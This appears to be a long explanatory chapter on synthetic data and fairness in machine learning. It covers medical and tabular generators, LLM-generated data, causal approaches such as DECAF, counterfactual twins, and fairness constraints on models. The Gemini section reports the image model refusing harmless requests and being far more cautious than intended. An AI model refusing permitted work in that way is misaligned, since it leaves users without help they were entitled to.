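A developer needs real test data from the target population to find out whether synthetic data helped. If the bank tests its model on more output from the same generator, it learns only how well the model fits that generator's output. Real data from the wrong population can also mislead. A hospital may find that synthetic patients improve a model's results on its own records, then sell the model to a hospital with different patients, where the improvement disappears or reverses. Fairness gains made without synthetic data can disappear in the same way. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing demographic shortcuts from models narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but that this fairness did not carry over to new settings.

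This creates a circular problem, since people usually want synthetic data because they lack data from the target population. Testing on real data can still be feasible because it needs fewer people than training. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of hundreds of records for testing and thousands for training. In the loan table, group B has only 16 creditworthy applicants. If the bank tests a model on them and it approves about 80%, that figure has a standard error of 10 points. With 100 creditworthy applicants, the error would be 4 points. At a base rate of 40%, the bank would need about 250 real applicants from group B, with labels it trusts, to get those 100.

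Developers of image generators have had an easier time. One company trained a captioning model on detailed, carefully chosen descriptions and used it to rewrite the captions in its training data, because captions from the web left out much of what the pictures showed. The captioning model was an outside source of information, and the company could test the generator on public benchmarks of detailed prompts, which showed that it followed instructions better.

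### Medical images

The strongest evidence that synthetic data can help under-represented groups comes from Ktena, Wiles and colleagues' *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024). They trained diffusion models on medical images, including some without a diagnosis, and generated images for each condition. When they also specified a group or hospital, they requested equal numbers from each and kept the proportion of each disease unchanged. They then trained classifiers on real and synthetic images together and tested them on real images from the original source and from other sources.

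Their hardest test concerned skin disease. The labelled pictures came from 16,530 cases in Hawaii and California and covered 27 conditions. The researchers kept at most 100 pictures from the less common sex in the training data. On new pictures from the same source, adding synthetic images improved the detection of three kinds of skin cancer by 27.3%. On 6,639 pictures from Australia, detection improved by 63.5% and the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. Duplicating pictures from the less common sex also helped, but narrowed the gap only slightly.

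For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on 201,055 images from one collection and tested on 17,723 from another. The average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. In the third test, on tissue samples from five hospitals, combining synthetic images with random colour changes raised accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5% compared with a plain model. But a model trained with the colour changes alone came within about 3% of that, so most of the gain did not require synthetic images.

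In an earlier version of the paper, Ktena and colleagues (2023) examined why the synthetic skin images worked. Three dermatologists each rated 488 of them and judged about half good enough to diagnose. They named the intended condition first for 56% of the images, about the same as the 54% that dermatologists had achieved on real ones. The synthetic images also seemed unusually typical of their conditions. The training data held fewer than 50 images of melanoma, only five of which specialists had labelled with high confidence, but the generator could produce any number of clear cases. Classifiers trained on the synthetic images also represented images from different countries more similarly, which suggests that they relied less on local details such as the camera or lighting.

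Kulynych and colleagues attribute the success to outside information. That fits the skin study well, because the generator was trained on unlabelled pictures from Australia and Colombia. It fits the X-rays less well, because that generator was trained on no images from the second collection, yet results improved more there than on the original one. Its training data did include some scans with uncertain diagnoses that the classifier never used. Another possibility is that the original data contained useful information that an ordinary classifier failed to use. In the first collection, about half the X-rays with certain other conditions also showed fluid around the lungs, which was much less common in the second. A classifier that relied on the fluid would do badly on the second collection, and varied synthetic images may have reduced that reliance. If so, a generator trained on the base data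 can sometimes help with new populations by helping a classifier use that data better.

The skin results also need caution because the sex that was scarce in training was the more common one in the Australian pictures, so any improvement for that sex counted heavily in the total. The researchers had also created the shortage by deleting real pictures, which a developer could simply have used. Ktena and colleagues themselves say that synthetic images should only supplement the collection of real data, and that developers should test the result on real patients, ideally from elsewhere.

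### Health records and census data

Results for tabular data are more mixed. In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) compared BayesBoost with four neural generators on 1,879 diabetes records and 10,000 synthetic records of heart disease risk. They ran each generator 150 times, trained classifiers on its output alone and tested them on records they had held back.

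BayesBoost's records were the closest to the originals. For diabetes, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.951 when trained on the original data, 0.947 on BayesBoost's data and 0.900 on the VAE's. When trained on data from two of the GANs, CTGAN and CopulaGAN, it scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The researchers left the neural generators on their default settings, so better tuning might have improved some of their results.

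BayesBoost was less successful at fairness, although it nearly doubled the share of some minority groups. One of the researchers' tests was equalised odds, which requires equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups. They compared each group with Asian patients, the smallest group of interest, using a ratio where 1 means equality. For White diabetes patients, the random forest's ratio was about 1 with the original data, 0.98 with the VAE's and 1.21 with BayesBoost's. Yet the VAE had generated no Asian diabetes patients in the sample the researchers plotted. These ratios are probably unstable because the test data contain so few Asian patients. Still, they give little reason to think that a classifier will treat a group fairly just because its training data contain more records of that group.

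*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* is more encouraging. Its generator, HealthGen, produces synthetic sequences of the measurements that hospitals record in intensive care, and users can specify a different mix of patients from that in the real data. The researchers found that in some settings, the synthetic patients made a classifier's performance less unequal.

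A generator can also reproduce the original data so faithfully that it preserves the bias. *Memisis* (2026) tested several generators on records of patients with schizophrenia or a mood disorder. In the original data, a classifier wrongly diagnosed schizophrenia more often in Black men than in White men, and this remained true with synthetic data from every generator. A diffusion model reproduced the original data best overall, including this disparity.

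Others reproduce some groups much less accurately than others. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, used nearly 490,000 records of Black and White people from a US census survey, with about ten White people for every Black person. They compared real and synthetic records two columns at a time and calculated the share of records that would have to change for the two to match. They also measured how much AUC a classifier lost when it learned to predict income from synthetic records. The figures below are for two of the generators, AIM and MST, without added privacy protection:

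| Generator | Mismatch with real records (White men / Black men) | AUC lost, in hundredths (White men / Black men) |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.2% / 12.0% | 0.7 / 1.3 |
| AIM, a separate model for each group | 1.6% / 3.0% | 0.7 / 1.4 |
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.6% / 16.0% | 7.9 / 8.0 |
| MST, a separate model for each group | 4.8% / 6.9% | 7.3 / 16.2 |

Every generator in the study reproduced Black people's records less faithfully. Experiments on artificial data pointed to two causes, whose effects added together: estimates from fewer records are less precise, and a generator may choose a structure that suits the majority but is too simple for the minority. Adding noise to protect privacy often made this problem worse for small groups, because the same amount of noise hides more of a weaker signal.

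Training a separate generator for each group greatly reduced the mismatch, as the table shows, but for MST it doubled the loss of AUC for Black men. Andrey and colleagues suspect that the separate generators missed patterns that matter for predicting income, even though they matched the records better overall. A developer who checked only how realistic the records were would therefore have chosen the option with the worst results for Black men.

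*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends measuring the quality of synthetic data separately for each subgroup, since a good average can hide a failure to reproduce a minority. Yet *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found that only two of seven representative methods for generating tables had been tested for fairness.

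### Language models as the outside source

Language models are attractive when a developer has only a few dozen records, because they contain a lot of outside information about people. In *Team, Then Trim* (2026), a pipeline of language models generated rows for a dataset on drugs, which the researchers had split into two subgroups by age, gender and ethnicity. For one subgroup, classifiers trained with these rows had a higher AUC than those trained using any rival method, at every sample size from 10 to 250.

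But the model's output depends heavily on which rows the developer has. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, gave four open language models between 20 and 100 example rows and varied who appeared in them. The share of Black people in the generated rows rose roughly linearly with their share in the examples. When more of the women in the examples had high incomes, more of the generated women did too, while the share of men with high incomes stayed near 50%. The models also reproduced an intersectional pattern in which Black women and White men had high incomes while White women and Black men did not.

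More examples made these effects stronger. Recasens and colleagues think of the output as a mixture of the model's own expectations and the examples. Put simply,

generated share ≈ (1 − α) × share the model expects + α × share in the examples

where α grows with the number of examples. Suppose a model expects 60% of people like those in group B to be creditworthy, the examples show 40%, and α is 0.8. The generated share will be about 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44%. The extra four points come from outside the bank's records, which is what it needs if the officers were too harsh. But they could equally come from a stereotype, and the bank has no way to tell from the generated rows. The four models in the study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest models today, and larger ones tended to follow the examples more closely.

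Some companies go further and use language models in place of people in surveys and product tests. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people. They told the models to answer as a member of one of 16 groups, such as Black women or people with impaired vision. They asked some people to answer for themselves and others to imagine how a member of one of these groups would answer.

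The models often sounded more like outsiders imagining the group than like its members. When the question was what life is like for a White person in America, this happened in 23 of 24 comparisons (four models, each compared on six measures of similarity). It happened in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers attribute the pattern to web text, which rarely identifies its author's group and, when it does mention a group, may well come from someone outside it.

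The answers were also too similar. Where people could choose among five positions, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, and the most likely answer leaves out most of a group's variety. In the loan table, an extreme case would be a generator that produced only the most common kind of applicant in group B, so that all 400 of its records were of people the officers refused.

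Wang and colleagues found partial remedies. Using a name that suggests a group, instead of the group's label, often brought answers closer to those of Black men and women. Raising the randomness of the output increased variety, but GPT-4 became incoherent before it matched the human range. The tests date from 2023, and newer models may do better. The differences were also small for narrower tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive, so the findings count most against synthetic opinions and life stories.

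### When models learn from generated data repeatedly

Generated text and records end up in later training data, sometimes unintentionally, and errors can build up. In a small group, chance alone can cause drift. Suppose the bank generates 40 new B applicants from its 40 real ones, trains the next generator only on those, and repeats this ten times. If each generator learns the current share of creditworthy applicants and generates new applicants at that rate, the share after ten rounds will typically be about 23 points away from the original 40%. In a group of 4,000, it would be about 2.4 points away.

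Real models can also drift in a consistent direction. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text based on a collection of short biographies. The gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared, and they widened most when models were trained repeatedly on their own output. In some cases the gaps grew even while the models got better at predicting text, the standard measure of quality. Andrey and colleagues also note earlier work in which unfairness appeared over several rounds of generation even though the original records were unbiased.

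The bank in the example could prevent most of the drift by going back to the records of the 40 real applicants in each round. That requires it to keep those records and to mark the synthetic ones clearly, which Ktena and colleagues also recommend for medical images that others may reuse.

### Diversity-washing

Synthetic people can also make a dataset look more diverse than it is. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call this "diversity-washing", and became concerned about it while using synthetic faces to evaluate a facial recognition system. A developer can generate any mix of skin colours and ages and report the dataset as balanced. But much of the variety in real faces comes from cultural practices, and adjusting a few measurable features may not capture it. The developer could then use the balanced figures to answer critics, and perhaps to justify using the system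 on the people those critics were worried about, without making it work any better for them.

This argument rests on one case and does not show how often the problem occurs. It is most convincing for test data. A test on real faces can reveal that the synthetic faces in the training set are poor, but the problem will go unnoticed if the test faces are synthetic too.

Whitney and Norman also worry about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data. A generator trained on people's photographs without permission can produce millions of faces of people who do not exist, which makes it harder to trace the original misuse or identify whose consent was missing. The objection does not apply to a generator trained only on pictures of people who agreed to this use.

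## Generating data that meets a chosen fairness rule

A generator that works as intended copies the patterns in its training data, including the 30-point gap between groups A and B in the loan table. A bank can also ask for synthetic data that deliberately differs from the real data, such as records in which both groups are equally likely to be creditworthy. Such data is meant to let anyone train a fair model, even if they know nothing about debiasing.

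### Penalising traces of the group

Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, added a second discriminator to a GAN. It sees a synthetic record without its group column and guesses the group. The generator does well when its records look real and those guesses fail. Put simply,

generator's penalty = penalty for unrealistic records + λ × penalty for traces of the group

The bank chooses λ, which sets how much realism it will give up for fairness. Treating every trace of the group as a fault is also a judgement, though a less visible one. If fewer people in group B have steady jobs, the generator has to remove that difference along with any prejudice in the officers' labels, and nobody has to explain why either is wrong. The fairness rule is also a choice. *Fairness GAN* (2018) describes a similar generator that can aim for equal opportunity instead of demographic parity by applying its fairness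 penalty only to synthetic records with a favourable outcome.

### Cutting arrows in a causal graph

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) requires a more specific decision. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one column to another means that the first helps to cause the second. For the bank, arrows might run from group to job history and postcode, and from all three to the loan decision. DECAF trains a separate small network for each column, using as inputs only the columns with arrows pointing to that column. It then generates each applicant one column at a time, with causes before effects.

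To stop postcodes from influencing decisions, the bank cuts the arrow from postcode to decision when it generates the data. The network that generates decisions still takes a postcode as input, so DECAF gives it one drawn at random from the whole table, while the synthetic applicant's record keeps the original postcode. Cutting the arrow requires no retraining, so the bank can use one generator to produce several datasets under different rules.

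Choosing which arrows to cut is a value judgement. Cutting only the arrow from group to decision gives fairness through unawareness. For demographic parity, the bank must cut the arrow to the decision from every column related to the group. It can also name some columns, such as job history, through which the group may legitimately affect the decision, and cut only the arrows from the other related columns. Van Breugel and colleagues call this conditional fairness.

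They tested the options on the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute:

| Training data | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.807 | 0.180 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.097 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 |

These AUCs are calculated on the assumption that the original records are correct. When the records are wrong, cutting arrows can make a model more accurate. In another experiment, van Breugel and colleagues changed some approvals in a credit dataset to refusals for one ethnic group. Models trained on DECAF's corrected data predicted the unaltered decisions better than models trained on synthetic data without the correction. The researchers knew which arrow they had added and could test against the unaltered decisions, but a bank that suspects its officers of prejudice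 has no unaltered records for comparison.

### Fair data that yield unfair models

Synthetic data can satisfy a fairness rule perfectly and still produce an unfair model. Xu and Zhang showed this with a deliberately naive generator that copied all the other columns of the Adult data and assigned sex at random. A simple classifier trained on its output had a parity gap of 0.002 on more of the same synthetic data but 0.158 on real data, because the other columns still acted as proxies for sex there.

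A classifier trained on FairGAN's data reduced the gap on real people to 0.046, with an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 84.7% for one trained on real records. The gap varied a lot across five generated datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.042, almost as large as the gap itself.

In the earlier steady-job example, 67% of group A and 37.5% of group B have a steady job. Suppose a generator gives steady jobs to 55% of each group and keeps the link between steady jobs and creditworthiness. A model that approves everyone with a steady job approves 55% of each group in the synthetic data. When the bank uses that model on real applicants, it approves 67% of group A and 37.5% of group B.

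*Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) tested TabFairGAN (Rajabi and Garibay, 2021), a generator that first learns to imitate the real data and then trains further with a penalty for unequal outcomes. Over most of the range of penalties tested, the synthetic data were fairer than the models trained on them. This gap disappeared with very weak penalties, when the synthetic data were not fair either, and with very strong ones, when the generator gave nearly everybody the most common outcome.

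DECAF avoids the mismatch in principle because its rule is based on the real population. If a column carries information about the group in that population, it must not help a model trained on the synthetic data predict the outcome. To meet demographic parity, the bank would have to cut the arrow from steady job to creditworthiness. The model would then be fair by that rule, but it would lose its best means of telling good credit risks from bad ones.

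A large recent test suggests that this loss accounts for most of the improvement. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) applied DECAF's three rules to ten generators, using Adult and the COMPAS data on reoffending. The rules narrowed the average parity gap on real people in every family of generators, but lowered AUC by about 0.08 for conditional fairness and 0.16 for demographic parity. With TabPFN, the generator that produced the most useful data, the parity rule on Adult left an AUC of 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

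Golob and colleagues then tested how much making a model less accurate would narrow the gap by itself. In a wider set of 11 datasets, they scrambled labels at random until the classifier had lost as much AUC as it had from the cuts. For TabPFN, this achieved 98% of the gap reduction from the parity rule and 82% of the reduction from conditional fairness. A bank could therefore get nearly the same parity without a causal graph by scrambling labels at random to make its model worse.

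Cutting arrows still has an advantage when an agency publishes data for anyone to use. People who train models on the data can skip a correction to the model, but they can't easily restore an influence that the agency removed from the data. Newer generators also make the approach faster. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) uses decision trees to produce a medium-sized fair dataset in about a second on an ordinary computer. Neither advantage makes it easier to decide which influences to remove.

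### A loan applicant and her twins

In counterfactual augmentation, a bank creates a twin from the other group for each real applicant, rather than generating a whole new population. The bank gives the twin the applicant's label and adds it to the training data, so that the model learns to treat the two alike. The bank can also test a model by comparing its predictions for each applicant and their twin. Under a definition published in 2017, a model is counterfactually fair if it would have made the same prediction had the person belonged to another group.

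What the twin looks like depends on the causal graph. Take an applicant from group B who has spent four years in her job and lives in the south of the city. Suppose the bank's model ignores the group and approves scores of 0.50 or more, where

score = 0.20 + 0.05 × years in job + 0.20 if the applicant lives in the north

In a narrow graph, the group has no effect on job history or postcode, so the twin differs only in group. In a wide graph, the group affects both, so they can change too. If people in group A have typically spent three years longer in their jobs, the twin has seven years in her job instead of four. She also probably lives in the north, as 50 of the 60 people in group A do.

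| Person | Group | Years in job | District | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicant | B | 4 | South | 0.40 | Refused |
| Twin, narrow graph | A | 4 | South | 0.40 | Refused |
| Twin, wide graph | A | 7 | North | 0.75 | Approved |

The model passes the test under the narrow graph and fails it under the wide one. The two graphs also produce different training data. Under the wide graph, a creditworthy northerner in group A with seven years in a job gets a twin in group B with four years and a southern address, also labelled creditworthy. This trains the model to treat the two careers as equal, but it does not establish whether both people would repay equally often.

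The bank cannot determine from its records which graph is right. The records show that 35 of the 100 applicants belong to group B and live in the south. According to the wide graph, this is because belonging to B leads people to live there. But an unrecorded factor, such as where people's grandparents settled, could have shaped both group and postcode and produced the same 35. More records of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well.

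Algorithms can infer some of the arrows in a causal graph from data, but often several graphs fit the data. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that DECAF can use any of these graphs for unawareness or demographic parity. Counterfactual twins require more knowledge of the causes, because they depend on the direction of the arrows and on hidden common causes, which generally cannot be corrected for.

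### The objection to switching sex or race

Some critics think it is a mistake to search for the right causal graph. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The difference vanished within departments, because women had more often applied to departments with few places per applicant. The usual causal graph has one arrow directly from sex to admission and another route through the choice of department. To separate the two, a researcher has to assume that one arrow can change while everything else, including the meaning of "sex", stays the same.

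Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. In their view, people's belief that mathematics is a male subject is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society, so sex in the social sense is not a separate trait that causes women to avoid mathematics. They compare this with religion. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than effects of it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if the religion had no Mass and no Pope, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. It is therefore unclear what effect being Catholic would have with Mass and the Pope's authority held constant.

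Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that constructing a twin requires a view of what race is. If race were a biological attribute, one could perhaps change it alone, but they consider that view scientifically outdated. If race is a position in a social hierarchy, changing it would change much of a person's life. They imagine Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 and is refused a mortgage she would have got with an income of $60,000. The claim that she would have got it had she not been Latina may be false if the non-Latina Nora still earns $40,000, and true if she would have earned more. Kasirzadeh and Smart would still allow such comparisons, but they ask developers to state what they hold fixed and why.

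One reply from causal modellers is that an experiment need only change how a decision-maker perceives somebody's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that the experiment still requires an account of what people perceive. Their objection seems too strong for simple cases. If loan officers give different answers to identical applications under different names, the bank has a problem whatever the correct theory of race is. But such an experiment cannot show whether a postcode or a short career is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

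The other reply is to separate the permitted paths by which an attribute can affect a decision from the forbidden ones. Golob and colleagues repeat an illustration from the work on DECAF, in which education may affect a hiring decision through the applicant's résumé, but race should not affect a loan through a postcode, a practice known as redlining. If the bank permits the path through job history but not the one through postcode, the loan applicant's twin keeps her four years of job history and moves to a northern postcode. Her score is then 0.60, so the model fails because of the postcode alone.

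This makes the disagreement much more concrete, but it does not refute Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that such paths can be separated. The list of permitted columns can also hide an injustice. In one set-up for COMPAS, Golob and colleagues treat the number of prior offences as a permitted path from race to predicted reoffending, but that path also carries any bias in arrests.

The objection is strongest against claims about individuals, such as what would have happened to this applicant had she been born into group A. It matters less if the bank treats the graph as a rule for its own conduct. The bank doesn't need to know where she would have lived in that case to decide that a southern address must not lower anyone's score.

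### Asking a language model for fair data

Language models can now write both synthetic tables and twins, which means that many of these choices are made in the prompt. In *FAIRTABGEN*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 200 hospital records and asked for realistic new ones that mirrored the examples in "causal fairness". The prompt named race as the sensitive attribute. It listed which columns might lie on a path between race and the outcome, a hospital stay of more than four days, but not which paths were unfair.

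A classifier trained on GPT-4o's synthetic patients and tested on real ones had a parity gap of 0.001, compared with 0.065 for one trained on real data, but its AUC fell from 0.851 to 0.644. The small gap may again be largely because the classifier learned little, though Nagesh and colleagues did not test for this. A classifier trained on DECAF's data had a gap of 0.012 and an AUC of 0.816, which most hospitals would probably prefer. GPT-4o also raised the share of Black patients from 18% to 49%, although the prompt included an instruction to keep the distributions of the examples. The study covers one dataset, and outsiders cannot inspect how the model processed its instructions.

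For text, the simplest twin swaps "he" for "she". Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, had GPT-4 rewrite whole sentences for the other gender instead. They then trained classifiers to detect whether a sentence mentions cash:

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Sentences about men | Sentences about women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
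| Original sentences | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 |
| With swapped words | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 |
| With GPT-4's rewrites (LGSA) | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 1.9 |

GPT-4's rewrites gave the best accuracy, but swapping words left a smaller gap at almost no cost. The task is also very easy, since searching for the word "cash" would solve it. We can therefore learn little from these results about sorting job applications, which Karri and Mallireddy suggest as a real-world parallel.

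Their examples are more revealing than the scores. In one original sentence, bridesmaids help a woman zip up her wedding dress. Swapping words gives groomsmen who help a man zip up his wedding dress, while in the LGSA version they help him fasten his tie. The LGSA version sounds more natural because it changes the clothes as well as the gender, as a wide causal graph would. It also replaces an unusual groom in the training data with a conventional one. The example illustrates Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point that gender involves much more than a pronoun.

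### Gemini's pictures of history

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini provided a widely seen example of what can happen when a generator's output departs from the observed world and users aren't told. Google had tuned its image feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not always produce the same type of person. The tuning also affected requests about history. Pictures of German soldiers of 1943 included Black and Asian people in uniform, and pictures of US senators of the 1800s included women of colour, although no woman sat in the Senate until 1922. Some users also found that Gemini refused to draw white people when asked.

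Google paused the generation of all pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote in a blog post that the tuning had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the responses were unacceptable.

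The mistake was to apply one rule to three different kinds of request. A picture of the past can be false. Records show who sat in the Senate, so inventing women senators is inaccurate and also conceals the fact that the institution excluded women. Where the records are thin, as for an ordinary street in a medieval port, a generator has more freedom, but it should still show what probably happened.

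Pictures of the present are harder, because one picture cannot show a percentage. A generator that always drew the most typical chief executive would draw only men. Another could match the real share of women across many pictures, but someone would still have to choose which population to use, since the share may differ between large American companies and businesses worldwide.

A picture of an ideal has no such standard. A school that wants a poster encouraging girls to consider running a company may reasonably ask for equal numbers of women and men. This misleads nobody as long as the person requesting the picture knows about the choice and the poster is not presented as a statistic.

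In August 2024, Google began letting its image generator depict people again, starting with paying customers. Chatbots' main models have since taken over image generation, and they can consider a date or place in the request when drawing people. In 2026, vague requests such as "a doctor" are still harder to handle, and each company sets its own default for them. OpenAI disclosed that, for DALL·E 3, a language model rewrites vague requests and may add details about the people in them. The US order on "unbiased AI" gives companies that sell language models to federal agencies a reason to make such adjustments visible.

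The same distinction applies to tables. Synthetic loan records in which 58% of each group is creditworthy may be good training material for a bank that has chosen parity, but they are a false record of what the officers decided. If the bank published them in place of the real records, a regulator looking for discrimination would find no gap between the groups.

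## Correcting the model instead of the data

A bank can also leave its records unchanged and correct the model during or after training. This is the usual approach with language models, because few organisations could clean or rebuild the enormous collections of text used to train them.

### A separate cut-off for each group

Suppose the bank's model scores every applicant in the loan table, and the bank lends to everyone above a single cut-off. It approves 90% of the 42 creditworthy applicants in group A (about 38 people) but only 60% of the 16 in group B (about 10), so the equal-opportunity gap is 30 percentage points.

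Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity as a measure and showed how to achieve it without touching the model. Each group gets its own cut-off, t, such that

P(R > t_A | Y = 1, G = A) = P(R > t_B | Y = 1, G = B)

Many pairs of cut-offs satisfy this equation, and the bank chooses the pair that costs it least. The bank needs only the score, group and outcome of each past applicant, so it can use the method on a model bought from a vendor.

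Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and achieving this usually involves some randomness. The bank may have to set two cut-offs for a group. Everyone above the higher one gets a loan, nobody below the lower one does, and a weighted coin toss decides the cases in between. Applicants who lose the toss might reasonably find this unfair.

Hardt and colleagues tried the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They imagined a lender for whom a loan pays only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of avoiding default:

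| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people when the lender used one cut-off for everyone. Equal opportunity removed that difference but cost the lender about 7% of its profit. Equalised odds cost far more because the scores predicted default less accurately for minorities, and the lender had to make its decisions equally inaccurate for every group, matching the group with the least accurate predictions.

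Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit as an advantage. A lender that predicts badly for a small group normally lends less to people in that group who would repay, so they bear the burden of its errors. Equal opportunity shifts that burden to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data. That seems right about the lender's incentives, although borrowers who default on the extra loans will also be harmed.

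Hardt and colleagues proved a limit of their own method using two imaginary lending cases. In one, the most accurate score relies partly on a sign of group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it relies only on wealth, which differs between the groups but determines who repays. Scores, groups and outcomes follow exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases, so a test that uses only those three must give the same result in both. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend their measure for finding possible problems, and say that passing it does not prove a system fair.

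### Building the rule into training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, make the fairness rule part of the training objective. For demographic parity, the task is to

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y), subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g

where ε is the largest deviation from the overall approval rate that the bank will accept. Their algorithm solves this in rounds. It trains an ordinary model, checks which group's approval rate breaks the rule by most, and raises the price of breaking it. It then trains another model at the new prices. After enough rounds, the mixture of all these models has close to the lowest error that the rule allows.

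Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, and the algorithm has added 0.20 to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtracted 0.30 for anyone in group B. (The adjustments have to balance across all applicants, and 60 × 0.20 = 40 × 0.30.) If an applicant has a probability s of being creditworthy, refusing them has an expected penalty of s. Approving them has an expected penalty of 1 − s + 0.20 in group A and 1 − s − 0.30 in group B. In group A, approval has the lower expected penalty when 1 − s + 0.20 < s, which means s is above 0.60. In group B, s only has to be above 0.35. Without the rule, both cut-offs would be 0.50. So when a model takes group membership as an input, training it under a constraint amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each group.

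Unlike Hardt's method, this one also works when the finished model has no access to group labels, because the bank needs them only for training. The model then has to narrow the gap through proxies, for instance by giving applicants with a southern address higher scores. In the earlier example with districts, that would also help the 10 southerners in group A, but not the 5 northerners in group B.

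Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with others on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations in the Dutch census. Within the statistical uncertainty, their method matched or beat all the others. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity, while separate cut-offs removed it but sometimes caused more errors. Most methods lost little accuracy, except on the Dutch census data.

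The mixture picks one of its models at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. A bank can search for a single good model instead, but this becomes impractical with more than a few groups. The method cannot enforce calibration, and its guarantees are looser for small groups because it estimates their approval rates from fewer people. The original version handles only yes-or-no decisions, but *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two classes.

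### Training against an adversary

FairGAN, which generates fair synthetic records, has a discriminator trained to infer each record's group. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) applies the same idea to a model's predictions. It trains a predictor together with an adversary, a second model that infers the group from the predictor's output. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the method aims for demographic parity. If it also receives the true label, the method aims for equalised odds, because the prediction then helps the adversary only if it contains information about the group that the label doesn't.

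At each step, the program adjusts the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

g_P − (the part of g_P that lies along g_A) − α × g_A

Here g_P is the direction that increases the predictor's error fastest, and g_A is the direction that increases the adversary's error fastest. Moving against g_P makes predictions more accurate. The middle term cancels any part of that move that would affect the adversary's error, so that improving the predictions never makes the group easier to guess. The last term increases the adversary's error, with strength α.

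This works with almost any neural network and with protected attributes that vary continuously, such as age. On the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues brought the error rates for men and women within about a percentage point of each other, while accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But their models tended to drift towards demographic parity, the wrong target, until they increased α gradually, and they warn that training quickly breaks down with poor settings. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) add that a new attacker can generally still recover the hidden attribute. They got fairer and more stable results with several adversaries, each trained to detect different traces of it.

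### Erasing the group from an embedding

Concept erasure removes information about the group from an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a person or text, before another model uses it. The best-known method is *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It is based on a theorem about linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. No such classifier can learn anything about the group from the embeddings exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

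Suppose each applicant's embedding has two numbers. The first averages 4 in group A and 2 in group B, and the second averages 5 in both. If the two numbers are uncorrelated, LEACE changes everybody's first number to 3.2, the overall average, and leaves the second alone. If they are correlated, it replaces the first number with the best straight-line estimate from the second, so more of the original information survives. For two groups, the general formula is

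new x = x − d × (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

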